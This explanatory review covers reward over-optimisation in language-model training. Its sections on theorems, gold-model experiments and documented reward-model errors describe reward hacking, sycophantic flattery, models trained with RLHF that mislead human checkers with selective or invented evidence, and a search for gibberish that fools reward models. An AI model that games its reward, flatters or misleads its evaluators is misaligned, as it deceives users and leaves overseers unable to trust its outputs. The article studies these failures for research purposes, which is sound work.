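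A second model of optimisation gives the same contrast. The developer accepts only answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold, instead of training with a penalty. When the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of true quality, nearly every answer accepted at a high threshold passes because of a very large error. The average true reward of accepted answers rises at first and then falls back to its starting level. If the error is independent of quality, it can't fall further, because a better answer always has a better chance of passing the threshold. It can end up lower only if the errors favour bad answers, as they do when a reward model overrates padding.

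The theorem for heavy tails shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Reinforcement learning might never sample an answer that the starting policy gives once in a billion tries. Kwa and colleagues expect the bad outcome to be more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, and they note that a bounded reward function prevents it. The theorem for light tails also has a weakness, because it assumes that errors are independent of quality, and they acknowledge that real errors probably are not.

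They also measured the tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens (the words and word fragments that language models write) roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. A direct search for high-scoring strings found none that a policy could exploit while staying close to the original model. Using the best string in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from that model and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

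These measurements suggest that heavy tails aren't the usual reason for over-optimisation in reward models of this type. But a sample of 16,000 texts provides little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and training can make such events common. The scores also combine quality and error, so their light tails make it likely, but not certain, that the error is light-tailed too.

### How much preference data can support

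A policy can't reliably choose better answers than its data allow it to identify. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, turn this into a bound. In their model, every possible answer has an independent true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each answer is a suitable response to a given prompt with probability *p*. The developer has *M* comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt, and the policy may move at most *K* nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The expected gain in true reward is then at most

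σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL limit, the starting policy's choice doesn't depend on the rewards, so the reward of its answer follows the original bell curve. A standard inequality then limits how far a shift of *K* nats can move the average. For every *t* > 0, the gain is at most

*K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2,

and the best choice, *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, gives σ√(2*K*).

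The data limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2*pM* draws from a normal distribution, and the expected maximum is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)). This bound holds however the developer uses the comparisons.

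The table shows the limits for *p* = 0.01.

| Comparisons | KL divergence at which the ceiling stops rising | Ceiling on the true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 nats | 2.87σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 nats | 3.58σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.17σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 nats | 4.69σ |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises the ceiling by only about 12%. Doubling the ceiling from its level at 300,000 comparisons would take roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ comparisons.

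Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the bound. With *M* comparisons available, the developer selects about √(2*M*) answers, compares every pair once, and lets the policy pick the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 answers completely. When the KL budget and the amount of relevant data are both large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound. This result still holds if the comparisons contain random errors, although it may require more data.

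The theorem limits the gain but doesn't prove that the true reward ever declines. Once *K* exceeds log(1 + 2*pM*), the limit stays constant as *K* grows. The reward model in the ranking construction gives each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons. On average, a policy's proxy reward then equals its true reward, so maximising the proxy can't reduce the true reward. A decline requires a reward model that is systematically wrong, for instance one that gives unfamiliar answers high scores that the data don't justify.

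The model also assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. Real reward models generalise between similar answers, which is why people train them. The parameter *p* also only roughly represents how well comparisons carry over between prompts. The exact ceilings in the table therefore don't apply to real systems. The experiments test the more general prediction that achievable gains grow like √(log *M*).

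Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on *M* of its comparisons, with *M* ranging from 600 to 300,000. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-*n* reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. Results were similar for an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

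The experiments clearly rule out rapid growth, but they barely distinguish √(log *M*) from log *M*. When the comparisons contain no errors, √(log *M*) fits significantly better for the two larger proxies. With about a third of the labels reversed at random, log *M* fits slightly better for the smallest proxy. The researchers increased *M* by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the results may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. They also used the true reward to find the best *n*, which a developer without access to the true reward can't do.

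### Unhackable rewards

A proxy would be completely safe to maximise if raising it could never lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how rarely this is possible. Let *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) be the expected rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

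*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, the reward functions are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that counts rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 points together, above the kitchen alone.

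Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. One such proxy ignores the kitchen when all rooms are worth 1 point. A robot that cleans only the attic half the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, earns 0.5 points on average from both the proxy and the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy and 1 point from the owner. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although the owner prefers the second.

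Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the set of policies contains an open region, an unhackable pair of reward functions must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same reward. A set contains an open region if it includes some policy along with every small adjustment to it. The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two reward functions weight these frequencies differently, some small adjustment raises one reward and lowers the other, which makes the pair hackable. Limiting the set to policies with a nearly optimal proxy reward, or to policies that are almost free of randomness, doesn't help, because those sets still contain open regions.

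Skalse and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for finite sets of policies, where every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without giving them all the same reward. The theorem fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line, a small gap that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects.

The definition is very strict because it treats a negligible disagreement the same as a disastrous one and counts policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. This would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which is enough to make the proxy hackable but is no cause for concern. They write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem's condition may also fail for language models.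 A network has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent form a thin slice of all policies and contain no open region. On such sets, unhackable proxies exist only in some cases.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, under which the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable only if maximising it gives a lower true reward than the starting policy did. This definition is closer to what developers worry about, but whether a given proxy meets it depends on the task.

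### Exploitable world models

The problem remains even with a perfect reward function if the agent plans with an imperfect *world model*, a learned predictor of how the environment responds to its actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two world models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. On any set of policies that contains an open region, any two world models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value.

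The argument for reward functions doesn't directly apply to world models, because expected reward isn't a weighted sum of a world model's probabilities. The new proof compares which small changes to a policy raise its value under each world model. If the two directions of fastest increase differ anywhere, some change helps under one model and hurts under the other. If they agree everywhere, the two models must give the same ranking of policies. The reward-hacking theorem follows as a special case, but the guarantee for finite sets of policies has no counterpart for world models.

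The paper also gives a more practical result. It ignores disagreements unless each world model prefers its own favourite by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two world models give to any outcome of a single action, including combined outcomes such as "state A or B". No disagreement larger than ε is possible if the agent plans ahead by no more than

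((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))/2

steps. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to δ = 0.0001, extends it only to 101 steps. Small errors therefore matter much more to an agent that plans far ahead.

### Why the true reward turns down during training

The theorems about hackability and exploitability show that some policy changes raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why training might raise the true reward at first and lower it later. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function increases fastest in one fixed direction across it. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than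 90°, training on the proxy from a point inside the shape initially raises both. When training reaches a face, it can only continue along the face, and the true reward may decrease in that direction.

In a simplified example, an assistant has two traits, accuracy *a* between 0 and 1 and flattery *f* between 0 and 3. The proxy reward is *a* + *f* and the true reward is *a* − *f*/2. Training starts with both traits at zero and raises them equally until accuracy reaches its limit at *a* = *f* = 1, where the proxy reward is 2 and the true reward is 0.5. After that, training can raise the proxy reward only by increasing flattery, which lowers the true reward. At *f* = 3, the proxy reward is 4 and the true reward is −0.5. This happens even though the proxy stays the same throughout and contains no noise.

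Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, using proxies that blended the true reward with a second random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. A decline was less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small.

If the developer knows that this angle is at most θ, a stopping rule provably prevents the decline. A step can lower the true reward only if it points more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction. The rule therefore stops training when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain from a step of unit length in the proxy's direction. In the example, θ is about 72° and the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 1 on the second, so training stops just as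 accuracy reaches its limit.

The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. It also guarantees nothing if the developer underestimates the angle. For a learned reward model, Karwowski and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to estimate the angle from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data. Estimating it directly requires a way to measure the true reward, such as expert judgement.

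Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The theorems support this premise to the extent that the turning point depends on errors the developer can't see. They give less support to the paper's further claim that a severe decline is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. Whether it is the default depends on how the errors of actual reward models relate to quality, and Karwowski and colleagues found no decline in about four-fifths of their experiments. But their environments were tiny and their proxies artificial, so that proportion can't be applied to language models.

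## Experiments that compare a reward model with a known true reward

To see how a reward model's errors relate to true quality, researchers need a separate measure of quality. Human ratings would work, but collecting enough of them is expensive. The effects are often small, so each point on a curve needs many ratings, and a reliable curve needs many points. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the human raters with a gold model, and several later experiments follow their design.

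### The gold-model design

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, its 2022 model for following written instructions. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score as better. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

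The proxies learned only from which answer won, but the researchers also had the gold scores, so they could see where the proxy scores diverged from them. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

One of the prompts was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy rated highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, the one it rated highest was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and a clear pattern appears only in the average over many questions.

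### The two curves

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score follows

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is not the weight of a KL penalty. For best-of-*n*, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β determines how quickly that gain falls as distance increases.

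The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log *d* − β, which is zero when log *d* = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
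| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β, twice the peak distance | e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the peak distance |

Because *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the whole gain in true reward is gone when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-*n*, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

The second formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting policy. Gao and colleagues also tried log(1 + *d*), which avoids this problem, but it was substantially worse at predicting scores at larger distances.

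They connect α and β to two of the Goodhart effects. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with *d*, so the difference between its slope and α measures how much of the optimisation goes into selecting noise. They attribute the downward bend, measured by β, mostly to extremal Goodhart, the proxy's errors on unfamiliar answers.

### A prediction made in advance

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, or 5.9 nats of KL divergence. They then drew up to 60,000 answers per prompt, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well.

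The researchers settled on the shape of this curve before they collected any data beyond 6 nats, so the later data could have contradicted it. A curve chosen after seeing all the data may fit only because the researchers tried many shapes. However, the test extends the range of *d* less than the number of answers suggests, because drawing 60 times as many answers increases *d* only from 2.43 to 3.16, or by 30%. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker, since the researchers chose it after seeing the data and could check it only by fitting the early part of each curve and comparing the result with the rest.

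### Reward-model size, data, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. For best-of-*n*, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. The peak distance depends exponentially on β, so a small fall in β can move the peak a long way. If α were 1, for example, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raise the gold score there from 1.8 to 3.1.

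More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no rule for the amount of data as clean as the one for proxy size. Aouad and colleagues later proposed one, the √(log *M*) rule for *M* comparisons. Their theory assumes that gold scores follow a bell curve, but the scores were lopsided for all four prompts they examined, so the rule appears to tolerate some departure from that assumption. However, they only selected from or reweighted a fixed pool of answers written by the starting policy, and a policy in training can produce answers that such a pool would almost never contain.

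Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They tested only two sizes, so they could easily have missed a trend.

A KL penalty had no measurable benefit over stopping training early. At any given KL divergence from the starting policy, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than policies trained without one, but the same gold scores. The penalty only made training settle closer to the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, developers can use a penalty to limit how far a policy moves from its starting point, but not to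 make moving a given distance safer.

They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning increased the divergence much more than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, because many changes to a policy add to the divergence without affecting either score. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows less optimization with reinforcement learning than with best-of-*n*. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

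### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the policy that would maximise expected reward less a KL penalty of weight λ. That policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(*y* | *x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/λ), where π_ref is the starting policy. Solving for the reward gives

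*r*(*x*, *y*) = λ log(π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can put this expression into the usual reward-model loss and train the policy directly. The policy then also serves as an implicit reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of λ. Instead of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, this win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. When λ allowed a large KL divergence, the best results came after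 a quarter of the training data, before the model had seen any comparison twice.

The decline is surprising at first because these methods never sample answers and score them during training. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to an under-constrained training objective. The comparisons determine only how the probabilities of the compared answers should change relative to each other, so the model can meet that requirement while moving probability to answers outside the comparisons.

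The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in *d*, the shape of the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiment therefore supports the rise and fall but doesn't show which formula describes it.

Quality also didn't decline in every case. The 1-billion model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the eventual fall in quality "a structural guarantee" for any flawed scoring system. These results don't support so strong a claim, but they don't refute it either, because IPO also kept the policy closer to its starting point, and quality might have declined if the policy had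 moved further.

### Repeated rounds of retraining

A developer can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, and every round follows the same curve from its own starting point, the total gain is

*k* · (*d*/*k*) · (α − β log(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*).

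Retraining therefore adds β*d* log *k* to the gold score. It reduces the losses on unfamiliar answers but not the optimization wasted on noise, which is part of α. The formula also implies that stopping every round at its peak would multiply the best possible gain by *k*. The gain can't keep growing indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million parameters, and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. When they restarted the policy from its original weights in every round, the score stayed positive in the fourth round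 even at large distances. But improvement slowed after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of that advantage must come from having more data, especially as 1,000 comparisons is below the threshold that Gao and colleagues observed. But training on the same number of comparisons, all from the latest round, also gave much better results than the first round. Fresh comparisons evidently help because they cover the kinds of answer the policy now gives.

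The formula describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended, and this version performed worst. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, while policies that restarted with similar data kept improving. Wolf and colleagues conclude that an over-optimised policy is hard to repair, partly because long training reduces the variety of its answers. Every round ran for 6,000 steps, whether or not the gold score had peaked. A developer might get better results by stopping each round at the peak, but would need a way to detect it.

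### Reward models that write out a judgement

The gold-model experiments described so far use proxies that return a single number. A *generative reward model* is a language model that outputs its verdict as text, often after writing out its reasoning. *Think-RM* (2025) presents such models as more robust than ordinary ones when data are scarce or answers are unfamiliar, the conditions that lead to over-optimisation.

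*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tests how well generative reward models work as training targets. It compares reward models that give only a verdict with ones that reason first, in eight matched combinations of policy and reward model. A gold model judged contests between the resulting policies, and the results gave each policy an Elo rating, as in chess. In seven of the eight combinations, the verdict-only reward model produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The exception involved the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters, which reached 1048 with a reasoning reward model of 4 billion parameters and 1013 with a verdict-only one. That 35-point gap means the better policy would win about 55% of contests.

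The reward model that is more accurate on test comparisons can be the worse one to train a policy against. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning reward models consistently beat verdict-only ones on validation tasks, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy trains against them. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal test loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size or amount of training data, but this may hold only among reward models of the same type. Rafailov and colleagues also found little or no relation between the accuracy of the implicit reward model and the quality of the policy for DPO and SLiC.

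The verdict-only models learned by imitating labelled examples and the reasoning models learned by reinforcement learning, so some of the difference between them could come from the training method rather than from reasoning.

### Errors that a gold model can't reveal

In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability". The gold model scored it 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48. The pothole answer is therefore better by the experiment's definition, though a person would presumably disagree.

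If the proxy and the gold model overrate the same kind of answer, optimisation can exploit the shared error and raise both scores, so the exploitation is counted as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated, and all of theirs used the GPT-3 architecture. Shared errors would make over-optimisation look milder than it is. The gold model is also least reliable at the far end of each curve, where the KL divergence is large and the answers no longer resemble those it was trained on.

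Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates real conditions, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. In the original experiment, the gold model was only twice as large as the largest proxy. Aouad and colleagues used one at least 17 times as large as their proxies, and Wolf and colleagues one at least 40 times as large. A larger gold model can make distinctions that a proxy can't learn, but both can still acquire the same bias from similar training data.

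The design also leaves out human mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The raters approved behaviour that looked right, so even a perfect model of their choices would have rewarded it. A gold model's labels are correct by definition, so this failure can't occur. The labels in the original experiment were also free of noise, whereas people often disagree, so a reward model probably learns less from the same number of human comparisons.

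Rafailov and colleagues partly avoid the problem of shared errors, because people made the training comparisons and GPT-4 made the final judgements. But a falling win rate could then partly reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and those people. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work. Without such tests, a developer can't use α and β from a gold-model experiment to calculate when to stop training a real assistant.

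## Reward-model errors found in deployed assistants and by direct search

Gold-model experiments measure how far a reward model's scores depart from quality, but they usually don't show which kinds of answer the reward model overrates. Researchers have found specific errors by studying how ordinary training changes a model's answers and by searching directly for text that the reward model scores too highly.

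### Long answers

Answers usually get longer during RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens with human judgements of long answers to questions, from 203 to 257 with user votes on technical answers, and from 59 to 94 with synthetic comparisons of chat replies.

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers of similar length and compared the scores within each group before and after training. Higher scores within groups accounted for 2% of the total gain in reward for the long answers, 53% for the technical answers and 27% for the chat replies. The 2% is uncertain, because few of the long answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. A run with a stronger KL penalty, which limited the growth in length,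 gave 15%.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. On three tasks, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons. Policies trained on the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. A preference for length among the judges may explain part of this result, but not all of it. For the long answers and the chat replies, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text than training on length did, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons.

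The training comparisons favored longer answers much less than the reward models did. The longer answer won in 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs in the three datasets, but among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. The reward models had learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. When the researchers balanced the data by length, the correlation disappeared on two of the datasets but was still 0.62 for the chat replies.

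### Flattery

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, a behavior known as *sycophancy*. One assistant wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training, to see whether human feedback rewards sycophancy. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though truthfulness also helped. The effect was small, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

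They also tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 assistant on 266 common misconceptions. In 95% of cases, it gave a higher score to a convincing, flattering answer that endorsed the misconception than to a brief correction. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had chosen each flattering answer as the best of 4,096 according to another reward model, so these figures are for unusually polished flattery.

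Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-*n* sampling with up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds measured, while reinforcement learning increased two. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so the reward model can't be its only source.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes flattery from agreement with a user who is right in three sets of human comparisons. Overall, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often in all three, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. On false moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while in a dataset designed to cover diverse values, people preferred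 the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that people generally reward flattery and models learn it from them. But a weak preference in the data can have a strong effect. In Singhal's first dataset, the longer answer won by a margin of only about 11 points, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Counting human choices doesn't show whether reward models exaggerate a preference for agreement in the same way.

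### Persuasive wrong answers

A reward model can also learn people's mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long passages, all with known correct results. Readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, the share of outputs they judged correct rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the share that was actually correct hardly rose.

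Wen and colleagues then looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers, readers accepted 41% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards. With one trained on general chat preferences, the share rose from 47% to 70%. For wrong programs, the share accepted rose by 18 points. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests.

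In the programming experiment, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, a rule that imitated how the students checked programs. The experiment therefore shows that training can exploit the habits of human checkers even without a learned reward model. More labels from equally hurried people would contain the same mistakes, so they wouldn't correct the error.

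### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The company's first explanation, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

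OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its combined changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

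OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release the update.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's account reports no test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the new reward signal contributed. They also can't tell whether the scores overstated how much users wanted flattery or predicted users' ratings correctly, in which case the mistake was to treat a momentary rating as the goal. The favourable user trial fits the second possibility better but doesn't rule out the first.

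### Gibberish with high scores

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* tests whether a reward model can give high scores not only to flattering or long-winded answers but also to text that any reader would reject. The researchers searched for such text using reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores as the only feedback and no requirement that the text be readable. Their main target was an open reward model based on Llama that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. They ran two versions of the search and repeated both on a second reward model, based on Qwen.

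| Text | Mean score, Llama-based model | Share above GPT-5's answer | Mean score, Qwen-based model | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimised gibberish, first version | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised gibberish, second version | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The optimised text was mostly repeated scraps of code and words from several languages. Random tokens scored low, so the errors cannot be explained by these reward models overrating anything unlike their training data. Random text almost never exposes the weakness, just as random noise rarely fools an image classifier.

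The researchers also scored shortened versions of some of the gibberish. On the Llama-based model, the full 2,048 tokens averaged more than +30, but the first 1,792 averaged about +7, well below GPT-5's answers. A policy that happened to write a shorter piece of such text would therefore gain little from it.

The search ran without a KL penalty, so it shows that such inputs exist but not that normal training leads to them. Suppose an assistant's starting policy gives each token of a 2,048-token gibberish answer a probability of one in a thousand. Always giving that answer would require a KL divergence of 2,048 × ln 1,000, or about 14,000 nats. The gibberish scores about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers, so the penalty would exceed the gain at any weight above about 0.002. Singhal and colleagues used a weight of 0.04, though with reward models on a different scale. Even without a penalty,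 the policy would have to produce such text by chance before training could reinforce it.

A search limited to readable text is closer to normal training than an unrestricted one. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used such a search to find errors in three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters.

Researchers can check every possible one-token answer by scoring each token in the vocabulary, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes. Reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma, differed in the values expressed by the words they favoured, and the researchers traced this difference to the pretrained models. The difference also appeared when they trained new reward models on the same amount of preference data from the same source. Correcting the preference data may therefore not remove every bias.

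### Models that score reasoning steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution as well as, or instead of, the final answer, which in principle makes it harder to earn a high score with bad reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested open process reward models for mathematics from the Skywork and Qwen families. Rewording a solution without changing its content almost always moved the score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the models often missed real errors. Adding an unjustified assumption to a solution lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.15 on average.

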